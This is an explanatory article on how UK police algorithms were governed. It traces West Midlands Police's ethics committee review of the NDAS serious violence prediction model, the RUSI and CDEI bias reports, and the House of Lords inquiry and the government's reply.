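# West Midlands Police's data lab and the National Data Analytics Solution in UK debates on governing police algorithms

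## The lab, the national project and the violence model, 2016 to 2020

West Midlands Police covers Birmingham, Coventry, Wolverhampton and the surrounding towns. It answers to a Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC), an elected official who oversees a police force in England or Wales and sets its budget. The PCC's plan for 2016 to 2020 required the force to measure crime by the harm it does, as officers noted in West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020). During those years, the force began using its own records to try to predict who would do the most harm next.

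West Midlands Police set up the Data Analytics Lab, its in-house data science team, in 2018. The models it built include the Integrated Offender Management (IOM) model, which estimates the chance that a known offender will move on to the most harmful offending. The force also led the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a Home Office project to build analytics tools for forces across the UK to share. Eight forces, including the Metropolitan Police and West Yorkshire, founded NDAS with the National Crime Agency. Accenture consultants worked on it, and West Midlands Police owned the models on the Home Office's behalf. Dearden (2019), in *Police testing technology to 'assess the risk of someone committing a crime'*, put the government's funding at £4.5 million for 2018-19 and a further £5 million after that.

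The force sought ethical advice while the national project was still a proposal. The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, and an independent ethics panel for policing reviewed the plan in *Ethics Advisory Report for West Midlands Police* (Raab, Cave and colleagues, 2017). Computer Weekly reported in *West Midlands Police turns to predictive analytics* that the reviewers raised a series of ethical issues but were "impressed by the serious attempt" to make the project ethical as well as lawful.

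In 2019 the PCC and the force set up a standing ethics committee to scrutinise projects. West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* provides for unpaid members: data scientists, a human rights expert, residents of the region, people from campaigning and crime-prevention groups, and one senior representative each from the force and the PCC's office. On any proposal, the committee can advise approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection, or it can ask for more information. For projects already in use, it can advise staying on course or changing it. The chief constable and the PCC must take the advice into account but need not follow it, and ordinarily give reasons when they don't. Papers and minutes go online unless there is a case for secrecy.

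The committee's written remit covered only the lab, and it reviewed NDAS models by agreement. Its chair, the legal academic Marion Oswald, acknowledged in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) that it had no power to demand information or insist that its advice be followed. She also sat on NDAS's stakeholder governance group, so she was not wholly outside the project. Still, because the committee routinely published its documents, anyone can follow what happened to one NDAS model almost meeting by meeting.

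### A list of future offenders

NDAS considered hundreds of possible uses and picked three for its first phase, which ran from September 2018 to April 2019: modern slavery, stress among police staff, and gun and knife violence. The last of these became the Most Serious Violence (MSV) model. The Home Office had asked broadly for new insights into serious violence, and NDAS narrowed this to the yes-or-no question of whether a person already known to the police would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months.

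NDAS set out its method in West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019). The team turned crime reports, intelligence reports, custody records and data on organised crime groups into indicators for each person. Some indicators were simple counts, such as past offences, times as a victim, or mentions in intelligence reports. Others came from software that scored free text from zero to one on how close its language was to guns and knives. Others measured how closely a person was linked to people charged with serious violence. The team trained several standard algorithms on data from before 2014 and tested them on data from 2015 and 2016. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did best.

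NDAS left ethnicity, gender and location out of the inputs, on the grounds that a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity. This dealt with only part of the bias problem, because the training data defined a violent offender as someone police had charged. If officers were likelier to catch and charge some groups than others, the algorithm was trained to reproduce that difference. Superintendent Nick Dale, who led NDAS for the force by 2019, accepted that nobody could consider using the model without an analysis of how ethnicity and location affected it.

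Descriptions of who the model would assess were also inconsistent. An earlier police lead, Superintendent Iain Donnelly, had told Computer Weekly that the interest was in people "who have already set out on a criminal journey". But NDAS proposed a risk score for everyone known to the police, based partly on how often each person had been a victim.

The main test of the model was its precision, the share of the people it flagged who went on to do what it predicted. NDAS claimed a precision of 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire. It had set a high cut-off of at least 50% to limit the number of people wrongly flagged (false positives). A high cut-off produces a short list that misses most future offenders, but NDAS partly wanted a short list. Dale said a force might struggle to work with more than 100 to 150 people.

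### November 2019: "more information"

Dale presented the model on 27 November 2019, with five people from Accenture in the room. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2019), the minutes of the meeting, records his strongest figure, the base rate, which is how common the predicted event is in the whole population examined. Of the about 2.4 million people in the data, roughly 1,300 commit a first offence of this kind, which is about 0.05%, or one person in 1,850. If more than half the people on a list of 100 would go on to commit such an offence, the model was about a thousand times better than chance. Dale called this "an unprecedented opportunity to intervene and change people's lives".

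The committee members almost unanimously thought 54% was very low. I don't think they misunderstood the statistics, despite the thousandfold improvement.

The base rate shows how hard it is to predict who will commit violence, but 46 in every hundred people on the resulting police list would still be there for violence they were never going to commit. NDAS had written that wrong forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights" and would at worst send resources to the wrong place. The committee thought that interventions based on false positives "could be very harmful".

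"Intervention" could mean any action that police or partner agencies take towards a person because of a model's output, from an offer of support to coercive measures. Dale envisaged "supportive public health-based interventions only". The members wanted that limit set out in a framework with red lines, and wanted to know what would happen when somebody refused the help. They also pointed out that a prediction has consequences just by being stored on a police system.

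Officers would also learn little from even a very precise list if they already regarded most of the people on it as high risk. Dale could not yet say whether they did, because NDAS had not finished reviewing the names. The members doubted that police data alone would identify people the police had missed, and noted that the data left out much of what is known about the causes of violence, such as childhood trauma.

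The committee had also seen no legal advice on the model and no data protection impact assessment specific to it, which would have analysed the risks of using people's data in this way. NDAS had attached an assessment for the project's phases and promised a legal review "in due course". The committee voted unanimously for option (e), which said that it could not yet advise on approval and needed more information.

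### The coding flaw

NDAS had described the model that November as nearly ready for use. By the following spring, it had found a flaw in the code that made the precision figures worthless. West Midlands PCC's *26032020 EC Agenda* (2020) notes that the committee considered the news by email because COVID-19 had prevented the meeting planned for 26 March.

One member called the error a "stark reminder" of the risk of coercive action against people whom nobody had reasonable grounds to suspect of future crime. The member also credited the team with finding its own mistake. NDAS replied that it would have made every effort to avoid coercive action based on machine learning alone. It is hard to know whether NDAS would have caught the flaw before launch if the committee had said yes in November, but the committee's answer left time to find it while the model was still out of use.

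Another member asked why NDAS was already trying out new versions of the question without a clear business need and before working out why the old one had failed. The committee chose option (e) again and advised NDAS to consider whether predicting violence from police data had an underlying problem, such as relevant information missing from the data. In its reply, which the West Midlands PCC published with the members' comments, NDAS welcomed the remarks about the limits of such tools and said it would develop the model to support decisions that forces were already making.

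### The redesign

NDAS brought the new version to the committee in July 2020 and, in West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020), withdrew the precision figures of 54% and 74%, saying that the true precision had been "significantly lower". After fixing the flaw, NDAS tried broadening what the model predicted. The original model required that the offence be a first offence, that it involve a weapon, and that the weapon be a gun or a knife. Precision was highest without any of these three conditions, so NDAS dropped them. The new model predicted any offence of most serious violence within two years by anyone in the data, including people who had committed one before.

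That is much easier to predict. NDAS now reported a population of about 400,000 and a base rate of 1.9%, roughly 35 times the old one. Even so, according to Oswald, precision was 38% at best. The improvement over random selection was now twentyfold, down from the thousandfold previously claimed.

The redesigned model also no longer served its original purpose of reaching people before their first serious offence. NDAS conceded that many of the people with the highest scores had already had a lot of contact with the police, and that in many cases someone had already tried to steer them away from violence.

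So NDAS proposed to use the scores alongside lists that forces drew up themselves. Officers would review the 100 highest-risk people and have to justify any action. A larger "elevated risk" group below them might include 2,000 people, of whom at least 600 would commit serious violence. Nobody in that group would face an intervention unless a force had also picked them by its own method. NDAS called the people on both lists the "focal cohort".

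Its worked example used Project Guardian, the West Midlands force's programme against knife crime. Guardian's method selected 65 people in one month, 29 of whom were also on the NDAS elevated-risk list. The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Guardian list | On both lists | On Guardian list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 29 | 36 |
| Would commit most serious violence within two years | 24 (37%) | 13 (45%) | 11 (31%) |
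| Would do so with a knife | 8 (12%) | 6 (21%) | 2 (6%) |
| False positives | 41 | 16 | 25 |

Precision rises from 37% to 45%, and 25 people who would not have committed serious violence drop off the list. But so do 11 of the 24 who would have. A force that worked only from the overlap would therefore miss nearly half the future offenders its own method had identified, and the people it set aside would have had a 31% chance of committing serious violence. The model does better on knife violence, which is Guardian's focus. The overlap keeps six of the eight future knife offenders while cutting the list by more than half.

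These numbers are very small. Drawing 29 names at random from the 65 would include 13 or more of the future offenders about 18% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck. NDAS called the results "preliminary". They came from a replication of Guardian's method on one snapshot of historical data, and NDAS said it would need to run the models several more times before it could be sure of the results. It also said the model was not ready for use and that it wanted the committee's views on the approach.

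### July 2020: "It advises rejecting the project"

The best argument for NDAS was still that its model did much better than random selection. Fewer than 2% of people picked at random from the data would commit serious violence, compared with 30% or more of those picked by the model. Where officers have limited time and the harm is a stabbing, a list that is wrong more often than right may still be worth having, particularly if the people on it are only offered help. NDAS added that the model would improve a choice that forces were already making.

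But no force picks people at random. Guardian's own method already had a precision of 37%, so the gain was eight percentage points, from a sample too small to support firm conclusions. The committee had already asked about existing police knowledge, and there were now figures on that question. There were also still false positives. In NDAS's own illustration of 2,000 elevated-risk people, as many as 1,400 would be labelled without going on to commit the violence. The double-list rule protected them from an intervention, but they would still have a police prediction against their names.

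How much harm a false positive does depends on what the police do next, but NDAS's July paper gave this only one short paragraph, about a future ethical framework and national guidance. Guardian was partly a support scheme, but a chief inspector told the same meeting that it also involved surge funding for an immediate police response to violence. West Midlands PCC's *14122020 EC Minutes Advice* (2021) lists overtime and extra officers on the ground among the things Guardian money paid for.

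West Midlands PCC's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) records some support amid the criticism in the 1 July discussion. One member thought the overlap idea made a lot of sense, given how poor the individual predictions were. Dale said early results for the overlap were better than those for either the model or the force's method alone. Another member complained that the committee had raised the same concerns from the beginning and that the project was being "pushed forward no matter what", and several others agreed. Dale answered that the model would not go ahead without the committee's consideration.

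The committee voted unanimously for option (d) in the terms of reference, "It advises rejecting the project". It found "insufficient information" on how the model would improve decisions about preventing serious youth violence, and on why NDAS considered the model accurate enough. It also wanted detailed safeguards to protect young people from injustice, including disproportionate effects on some groups and coercive interventions. It had raised these points more than once without getting a clear answer, so it advised that the project, as it stood, be discontinued.

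Oswald later wrote that the advice rested mainly on the model's lack of statistical validity, with precision of 38% at best, and on weak safeguards around coercive interventions. The minutes are a little more cautious, since they specify no acceptable level of precision and leave NDAS to justify its own. It is therefore unclear whether a better-documented model with the same precision, firmly limited to voluntary support, would have been acceptable.

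At the same meeting, the committee advised approving two other NDAS models: the modern slavery model with minor amendments, and a model for finding organised exploitation with major ones. NDAS listed the violence model as paused in a paper for the committee's November 2021 meeting, West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022). A year later NDAS itself had stopped, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023).

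## The RUSI studies and the government's bias review, 2018 to 2020

While the ethics committee was questioning NDAS about its violence model, the government was deciding what to do about police algorithms in general. Much of the government's evidence came from two researchers, one of whom was Oswald, the committee's chair.

Oswald's work on the subject began before the committee existed. In September 2018 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security research institute, published a report on machine learning in policing. Oswald wrote it with Alexander Babuta of RUSI and Christine Rinik, a law lecturer, according to the University of Winchester's *Police Use of Machine Learning Algorithms Needs New Regulatory Framework*. Lander (2018) reported in *Police machine learning may have 'unintended consequences that are difficult to anticipate'* that forces were starting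 to try out predictive tools without clear guidance on how to run a trial, and that the three urgently wanted such guidance.

In 2019 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the government's expert advisory body on data and AI, commissioned RUSI to do further research on the subject. The research was for the policing part of the CDEI's review of bias in algorithmic decisions, which also covered recruitment, financial services and local government. Babuta and Oswald wrote a briefing paper in 2019 and a full report in February 2020. The CDEI published its review in November 2020.

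### How bias gets in

For their briefing paper, *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, Babuta and Oswald interviewed 13 people from UK law enforcement agencies and five academics and legal experts. They also held two roundtables in London in July 2019, one with 16 people from companies that sell technology to the police and one with 27 people from police forces, campaign groups, government, universities and the law. They also reviewed the literature, but did not test any algorithms themselves.

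They first asked whether the tools work, since a force that can't show this may be unable to justify a tool as legally necessary. The evidence for maps of where crime will happen was fairly good. In UK field trials, software was about twice as likely as police analysts to predict the right places. The evidence on scoring individuals was weaker. Decades of research suggest that statistical forecasts are more accurate than unstructured professional judgement under controlled conditions, but experts disagree about how much a forecast that holds for a group reveals about one person in it.

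One academic at the July roundtable said machine learning was "really terrible" at predicting rare events. Four months later NDAS presented its violence model, which was meant to predict a rare event. Babuta and Oswald also pointed out that a tool's predictions become harder to check once officers act on them. If officers intervene and the person never offends, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the intervention worked.

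Babuta and Oswald defined bias broadly, to include discrimination on grounds that equality law protects, such as race or sex, and unjustified worse treatment of any other group, even one created by an algorithm. Their definition also covered decisions that were unfair, or looked unfair, because somebody had in effect made them in advance. Bias could enter at each of four stages of a project, so cleaning up the data would not remove all of it.

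The first is the choice of problem. Critics of predictive policing had complained that it concentrated on low-level nuisance crime, and therefore on poor neighbourhoods. An academic gave the example of police who think of a "gang" in terms of one demographic group and then collect data that fits that idea. Funding can also skew the choice. General police budgets had fallen since 2010 while special funds were available for digital projects, so forces had a reason to describe social problems as ones software could solve.

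At the design stage, developers decide what to predict and which data to use. One officer told the researchers that police stopped and searched young black men more often than young white men "purely down to human bias", and that this bias entered the data. A model trained on such data may lead police to focus on the same people and places and so record more crime there, which appears to confirm the model's predictions. Poorer people tend to use public services more, so the police often hold more data on them, and a model may score them as higher risk as a result.

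An algorithm can still be biased when its developer leaves out sensitive characteristics, because data such as postcodes and the number of times police have stopped and searched someone can stand in for ethnicity. Leaving out age and sex may also make the algorithm less accurate, since men commit more violence than women and offending peaks in the teenage years, but including them may invite a discrimination claim.

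Testing can hide these problems. A model is usually less accurate when a force applies it to new people than when it is tested on past records, and a good overall figure can conceal many wrong predictions about one group. Developers who test only the algorithm also don't learn how officers will use its output.

Once an algorithm is in use, officers may trust its score too much and disregard what they know about a person. One officer said approvingly that colleagues often disagreed with their algorithm. Another warned that "professional judgement might just be another word for bias". Even a low score can do harm if officers take it to mean that someone with serious problems needs no help.

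Babuta and Oswald were equally sceptical about oversight. Their diagram of the whole process listed the ways oversight can fail: overseers may lack expertise, influence or independence, see only part of the information, or look only at the data science. The West Midlands committee had strong expertise and asked about much more than the data science. But it was only advisory, so its influence depended on the force and the PCC.

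### The 2020 report

Sixty-nine people took part in the research for the full report, Babuta and Oswald's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales* (2020). Its main finding was widespread concern within law enforcement about the lack of official national guidance on using algorithms. Participants wanted such guidance urgently, and the 2018 report had called for something similar.

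Police Professional's *'Ethical oversight needed' for police data analytics* (2020) reported that forces often started projects without a clear business case and misunderstood claims about predictive accuracy. Data scientists drove much of the work, with comparatively little attention to criminology or the law. Within weeks, the West Midlands committee was considering NDAS's disclosure that its own precision figures were worthless.

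Babuta and Oswald also questioned the usual argument for these tools, that they help forces cope with fewer staff. Police may generally intrude on people's privacy only where it is necessary. If a force with enough officers could deal with the problem less intrusively, they wrote, one could argue that the tool isn't necessary. The standard is hard to apply, because no force has all the officers it wants, and stabbings are just as serious when a force is short of staff. But it requires a force to compare a tool with the alternatives, which NDAS had struggled to do.

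The Babuta and Oswald framework set out one standard procedure for all projects rather than separate rules for each technology. It included legal, ethical and operational advice from the start, a common testing process, and checks for discrimination throughout. Developers would have to consider how officers would use a tool and what interventions might follow.

A force would first carry out an "integrated impact assessment" covering data protection, human rights, discrimination, accuracy and effectiveness. As Police Professional reported, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which chief officers coordinate national policy, would write the guidelines with the Home Office. The police inspectorate would check that forces followed them. A new national group would keep a catalogue of every algorithm that informed forces' operational decisions. The NPCC's lead on information management,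 Ian Dyson, welcomed the report and promised to consider the recommendations.

Babuta and Oswald suggested regional digital ethics committees to provide independent scrutiny, because a specialist committee for every force could cost too much. The committees would have consistent terms of reference and transparency rules. This would have spread something like the West Midlands arrangement across the country, though a regional committee might be more independent of any single force and would probably know less about how that force's officers worked.

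They also wanted police to call these tools "classification and prioritisation systems" instead of "predictive policing" or "risk assessment" tools. They argued that a high score places someone in a group that needs more attention, and does not mean that the police expect that person to commit a crime. The new term is fair, since most people on such a list will never do what the model predicts, but it would do little to help them if officers treated them as dangerous anyway.

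### Oswald's two roles

Oswald chaired the West Midlands committee throughout this research. The committee held its second formal meeting on 24 July 2019 (West Midlands PCC, 2019), and RUSI and the CDEI held their roundtable with police and academics the next day.

She disclosed the connection. The author note at the end of the Babuta and Oswald briefing paper gives her position as chair, as does Babuta and Oswald's page on RUSI's website, and the West Midlands PCC page on the committee's members lists her RUSI fellowship. The overlap went a little beyond her own role. Babuta and Oswald thank four people by name in the paper for comments on a draft, including Pete Fussey, who was already on the committee, and Jamie Grace, who was its vice chair by July 2020, according to West Midlands PCC. The acknowledgement does not mention the committee.

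In her 2022 article on the committee, Oswald accepted that critics could call her "too close to the process" and likely to be overly supportive. She answered that a researcher needs to be close to the police to understand how they work. To keep some distance, she drew the article's themes from the published minutes and relied on anonymous peer reviewers to challenge her.

There is little sign that she judged the idea of ethics committees leniently. She and Babuta had listed such committees' weaknesses, and her own committee rejected a flagship national model five months after the RUSI report. The bigger problem was that the research was not a fully separate source of evidence for judging the West Midlands arrangement. The CDEI used it alongside its own conversations with the force and the PCC's office.

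### What the CDEI recommended

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) had expected to finish much sooner. On its page for the briefing paper, *Report commissioned by CDEI calls for measures to address bias*, it promised recommendations in March 2020. In *What next for police technology and ethics?*, published that February, it changed the date to April. It also praised the "transparent way" in which the West Midlands committee published its discussions.

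The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), appeared on 27 November 2020. CDEI staff had met representatives of West Midlands Police and the PCC's office several times and observed a meeting of the ethics committee. The force had also given interviews for the RUSI research and helped with the CDEI's framework for police projects. The CDEI described the force as a leader in data analytics and said it would watch how far other forces copied the committee. It also suggested, in the chapter on local government, that councils might learn from police ethics committees.

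The CDEI did not recommend a data ethics committee for every force. It found that all forces in England and Wales had some kind of local ethics committee, but that these lacked the resources to examine digital projects. It was unclear whether forces should train their existing committees, set up specialist ones, or share a regional or national body, so the CDEI suggested reviewing the existing committees first. It also described Avon and Somerset, where the force had no data ethics committee but rechecked its predictive models every quarter. A committee that advises before launch can't replace such checks, because a model may get worse in use.

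In its one formal recommendation on policing, Recommendation 3, the CDEI asked the Home Office to define which national policing bodies were responsible for data analytics, give them access to expertise and empower them to set standards. As a first step, it said the Home Office should support existing work by the NPCC and others on guidance and ethical oversight. The recommendation responded directly to RUSI's main finding, but left the hardest choice, who should be in charge, to the Home Office, which was funding NDAS.

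For forces and their suppliers, the CDEI offered advice in three areas.

Its first piece of advice was to complete RUSI's integrated impact assessment before investing in a tool "as a full operational capability". The assessment would establish the legal basis and the rules for using the tool. Taken literally, this advice would allow a force to spend years developing a model before doing the assessment. The violence model was still in development when the committee asked for the missing legal advice.

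The CDEI also told forces to treat an algorithm's output as a form of police intelligence and attach a confidence rating showing how uncertain it was. Officers would then have to weigh a score like any other information that might be wrong. This is a sensible answer to the worry that a number looks more certain than it is, but it also carries a risk. The violence model counted how often people appeared in intelligence reports, so if forces filed predictions in the same records, new predictions could be based partly on earlier ones.

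Finally, forces needed the right to access the software they used, and national regulators needed to be able to audit the underlying models. Suppliers should not be able to refuse by citing intellectual property.

The CDEI's framework had become more modest by November 2020. In 2019 Babuta and Oswald had expected a code of practice, and wanted it to make clear who would regulate the police and enforce the standards. The CDEI's draft was instead a set of questions for police project teams and senior officers to ask themselves at each stage of development. Examples in the CDEI's February article included whether a technical tool suited the problem and whether the police held good data on it. These are close to the questions the committee put to NDAS, but a team could go ahead with a project even if it answered them badly. When the review came out, the CDEI had tested the draft only with a small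 group and had not yet released it widely.

### "No current evidence" of racial bias

The CDEI wrote in its policing chapter that there was "no current evidence of police algorithms in the UK being racially biased", although it saw a clear risk that they could entrench human prejudice. Babuta and Oswald, writing for RUSI, instead found too little evidence to assess how far bias occurred in practice in England and Wales, or whether it led to unlawful discrimination, Police Professional reported. They could not say whether American findings of racial bias applied to Britain, and they called for more research.

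"No evidence" of bias would have been reassuring if researchers had checked a range of police algorithms, but few had. NDAS itself had not yet done so when it first presented its violence model. The CDEI's statement may have been literally true, but it could easily give readers the impression that British tools had been tested for bias and found to be free of it.

Such a test is also difficult to design. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 people, 100 of whom commit a violent offence. Police charge 60 of the offenders in the first group and 30 in the second. A model trained on charges would rate the first group as twice as dangerous, and it would look accurate if its developers checked it against charges. To detect the error, they would need a measure of offending that did not depend on whom the police had caught.

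The claim also fits poorly with the CDEI's own chapter, which discussed the Gangs Matrix, a Metropolitan Police tool for identifying people at risk of committing or suffering gang violence. Amnesty International had objected that black boys and young men were over-represented on it, and the data protection regulator had found that it broke data protection law. This was evidence of a problem with a British police prioritisation tool, although neither the over-representation nor the breach proved that an algorithm was biased. The CDEI had been less reassuring in 2019, when it said on its page for the CDEI briefing paper that the lack of consistent guidelines "may be leading to discrimination in police work".

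### The case the CDEI left out

The CDEI's review mentioned neither the violence model's coding flaw, which had been public for months, nor the committee's advice in July to reject the redesigned version. Its policing chapter names NDAS once, to say that West Midlands Police led it. Its example of a West Midlands model is the IOM model, which was not yet in use.

The CDEI gave no reason for the omission. It had planned to publish in the spring, so much of the chapter may date from before the July meeting, and it may have preferred examples that forces were using or still developing. But the omission weakened the chapter, because the CDEI complained that there was little evidence for the accuracy of police algorithms while leaving out a national project whose headline accuracy had fallen sharply.

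The case would also have shown readers more clearly what the committee could do. The committee's questions had helped keep a faulty model out of use, which is a stronger reason to copy it than the fact that it publishes minutes. But NDAS had found the coding error itself, so a force that relied on a similar committee to catch such errors would have been making a mistake.

### The "fig leaf" objection

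The CDEI included one serious criticism of ethics committees, from a campaign group representative who had told RUSI's researchers that the committees could "act as a fig leaf over wider discussions" that the police should be having with the public. The worry is that a force can point to its committee as proof that it has dealt with the ethics, when most people know little about the tools. The CDEI cited a survey by the charity RSA and the AI company DeepMind, in which 83% of people were not very or not at all familiar with automated decisions in criminal justice and 60% opposed them.

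Supporters of the West Midlands committee replied that it had made the police more open. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The emergence of predictive policing*, the force had to publish its proposals and the committee's minutes and advice, and had "courageously presented to the world" much of its work on AI. The committee also included community representatives, and its members pushed for a wider discussion. In March 2020 one told NDAS that "now is the time" to begin its work on public engagement and transparency (West Midlands PCC, 2020).

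Later critics broadened the objection. In *An English police force created its own ethics committee*, Kayser-Bril quoted Griff Ferris of the legal campaign group Fair Trials, who expected the police's goodwill to disappear if a real conflict arose. Benoît Piédallu, of the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, thought such committees could make it easier to underfund proper regulators. The committee's terms of reference also allowed the police to bypass it on matters they considered purely operational, very urgent or involving extremely serious crime. Oswald told Kayser-Bril that other forces could copy the arrangement, and Tom McNeil, who had helped create the committee, said it kept the models' outputs under strict control.

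The published record is good evidence that the committee was not just for show. The rejection of the violence model is better evidence, since a force looking for cover would hardly want its advisers to reject a national project in public. But neither resolves the original complaint about public debate. Publishing minutes lets people read about a decision but doesn't give them a say in it, and the committee saw proposals one at a time, after the police had decided what they wanted to predict. Oswald later acknowledged that the committee had neither the remit nor the resources to review the idea behind many of these projects, that the police should use risk scores to act before a crime happens.

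## The House of Lords inquiry and the government's reply, 2021 to 2022

The CDEI had left open whether every police force needed its own data ethics committee or whether forces could share a national one. Police Oracle's *Calls for national approach to ethics within tech projects* reported that the West Midlands PCC's office was calling for a national committee to scrutinise new police technology. In July 2021, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2021) also announced plans for an "Ethics Institute", to be run with other forces and law enforcement agencies. Tom McNeil, by then the assistant PCC, said it would help others learn from the region's experience and build stronger links with the public.

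The idea gained some official support in November 2021, when Parliament heard during a debate on a policing bill that work was under way on a national model for data ethics that would build on the West Midlands committee (Parallel Parliament, *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill Debate*, 2021). It was unclear whether a national body would have any legal powers, and the House of Lords and the government later disagreed on this point.

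### What the peers saw and heard

The Lords is the unelected upper house of Parliament, and its members are called peers. Its Justice and Home Affairs Committee, formed in April 2021, chose new technology in the justice system as its first subject. Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee, whose members included a former Home Secretary and a former director of the civil liberties group Liberty. The committee received 55 written submissions and questioned 20 witnesses, according to *The inquiry and the Committee's work*, an extract from its report.

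The Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee began in June 2021 by asking three academics what technology the police were using. Carole McCartney, a law professor, said she knew only "snippets" and could not think of anyone who would know more. She mentioned West Midlands as a force whose ethics board let outsiders hear about possible tools in advance. Charles Raab, who had co-written the 2017 advice on the plan for NDAS, said there was little systematic research on the claimed benefits or alleged injustices of these tools. The transcript is in *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021).

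West Midlands Police gave the peers a private briefing on 13 July. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Private meeting* (2021) lists four projects for discussion: the modern slavery model, a dashboard of criminal networks, an analysis of rape and serious sexual offences, and the lab's IOM model. The list did not include the violence model, although the ethics committee had advised rejecting it a year earlier. Because the briefing was private, it is hard to know whether anyone raised the violence model.

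Samantha Kenny, the inquiry's clerk, and Achille Versaevel, its policy analyst, then observed the ethics committee's meeting of 21 July and questioned its members in private. Hamwee later told the Lords that the two had in truth written the report.

According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *2021 07 21 EC Minutes and Advice* (2021), the lab returned to the ethics committee with a model for forecasting knife crime hot spots four weeks ahead, which it had improved with help from the committee's data scientists. Members still found it hard to judge the ethics without knowing how Project Guardian would use the forecasts. They advised approval with minor amendments and asked to discuss the trial as it developed.

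NDAS also presented its organised exploitation model, which placed people on a scale from victim to perpetrator. One member objected that being 19 moved a person one point towards the perpetrator end, because gangs exploit adults too. Another suggested deducting points for under-18s without adding any for adults. The committee advised major amendments. A problem like this would be hard to spot from the model's accuracy alone.

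Oswald, who chaired that meeting, was also the inquiry's specialist adviser and sat on the CDEI's advisory board. The peers' high opinion of West Midlands Police was therefore not fully independent of the RUSI and CDEI work, although they also heard from many people with no connection to the force.

The committee's last witness, in January 2022, was the policing minister, Kit Malthouse. He described the government's enthusiasm for police technology as "enormous" and spoke of using data to identify people "likely to be murderous". Hamwee replied that nobody had specifically mentioned predicting offenders at that level to the inquiry before. But NDAS had spent much of 2019 and 2020 trying to predict serious violence, and that work had produced the most detailed public evidence on the kind of prediction Malthouse was describing. He brought up NDAS several times, including its work on modern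 slavery, and said that it was being evaluated. The transcript in the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2022) shows that neither he nor the peers mentioned the violence model.

Lord Hunt, a Conservative peer, asked Malthouse whether the West Midlands committee might inspire a national one. Malthouse thought local ethics committees were a good idea but was wary of a national one. "Are we not the national ethics committee?" he asked, meaning Parliament.

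### Certifying a tool and watching its use

The Justice and Home Affairs Committee published its report, *Technology rules?*, on 30 March 2022. It called the situation "a new Wild West". All 43 forces in England and Wales could buy or commission whatever tools they liked, and no tool had to meet a minimum scientific or ethical standard first. The committee counted more than 30 public bodies, programmes and initiatives with a role in governing the technology, but found no central record of which tools forces were using.

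The Lords committee wanted Parliament to pass a law setting out general principles, with detailed regulations under it. It also proposed a single national body, independent of government, with its own budget and a basis in law. The body would set minimum standards and certify tools before forces bought or used them. Computer Weekly's *Overhaul of UK police tech needed to prevent abuse* reported that the body could also impose moratoria. Forces would still choose their own tools, but only from those the body had certified.

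In the later debate, Hamwee compared certification to the kitemark, a British mark showing that a product meets a set standard. Baroness Primarolo, a Labour member of the inquiry, compared the body to NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service. The body was not modelled on West Midlands.

The West Midlands example shaped a separate proposal for specialist ethics committees. The peers wanted these committees to have a basis in law and to examine a tool throughout its life and in the setting where officers used it. They also urged the government to continue its work on a national data ethics body inspired by the West Midlands committee. Oswald (2022), in *Lord Geidt and the wild west of policing technology governance*, quotes their condition that this body have "independence, resources, and statutory underpinning".

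The violence model shows why a force might need both certification and an ethics committee. An independent tester who reran the code in 2019 might have found the coding flaw, which the ethics committee could hardly have spotted from NDAS's papers. But the committee asked what officers would do with the list, and a tester could have confirmed the redesigned model's precision without raising that question. The answer could differ between two forces using the same certified tool.

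A certificate can also go out of date. The lab promised to check the knife crime model's accuracy every time the model ran, and to report back to the ethics committee if the lab had to rebuild it. A national certifier would not see the results of those checks unless someone required the force to send them.

The peers also recommended a mandatory register of algorithms. The government was already piloting a voluntary standard for public bodies to publish information about the algorithms they used. The peers wanted to make it compulsory for advanced algorithms that were used in applying the law and had implications for individuals. Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reported that public bodies could face penalties for refusing to comply. A register would have partly answered the peers' opening question to McCartney, but it would not have shown whether the tools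 worked.

### The government's reply

The government replied on 23 June 2022, rejecting most of the recommendations, as Computing's *Government rejects Lords proposals on police facial recognition* reported. Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat peer who had not served on the inquiry, summarised the main objections when the Lords debated the report that November. The government thought certification could be expensive and create false confidence. It feared that a legal duty of transparency would lead forces to publish only what the law required. It opposed statutory ethics groups with the power to "veto deployment" because their members would be unelected. It also said police training was a matter for the College of Policing.

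Hamwee wrote to the Home Secretary in July that the peers were "disheartened". They thought the government was more satisfied with the existing arrangements than the evidence justified.

The debate took place on 28 November 2022, and Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022) has the full record. Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister who replied for the government, said he agreed with the peers about many of the challenges but was "not presently persuaded" by their overall recommendations. He argued that people acting in bad faith could game a certification scheme, and that a force might rely on a certificate instead of its own judgement. Even a tool that works may be unnecessary or disproportionate in a particular case.

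Hamwee herself gave some support to the worry about false confidence. At a workshop on the report the week before, someone had brought up thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects. The lesson was that the tests have to be right, because otherwise a company can defend itself by saying its product passed them. This is a good reason to design the tests carefully and keep checking tools after launch, but a weaker reason to have no national tests, since forces were already relying on suppliers' claims that nobody had independently verified.

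The government's worry about transparency has a similar problem. A legal minimum would not stop a force from publishing more, as West Midlands already did without any law requiring it. Some forces might well treat the minimum as the most they need to publish, but the voluntary system had left even specialists unsure what the police were using.

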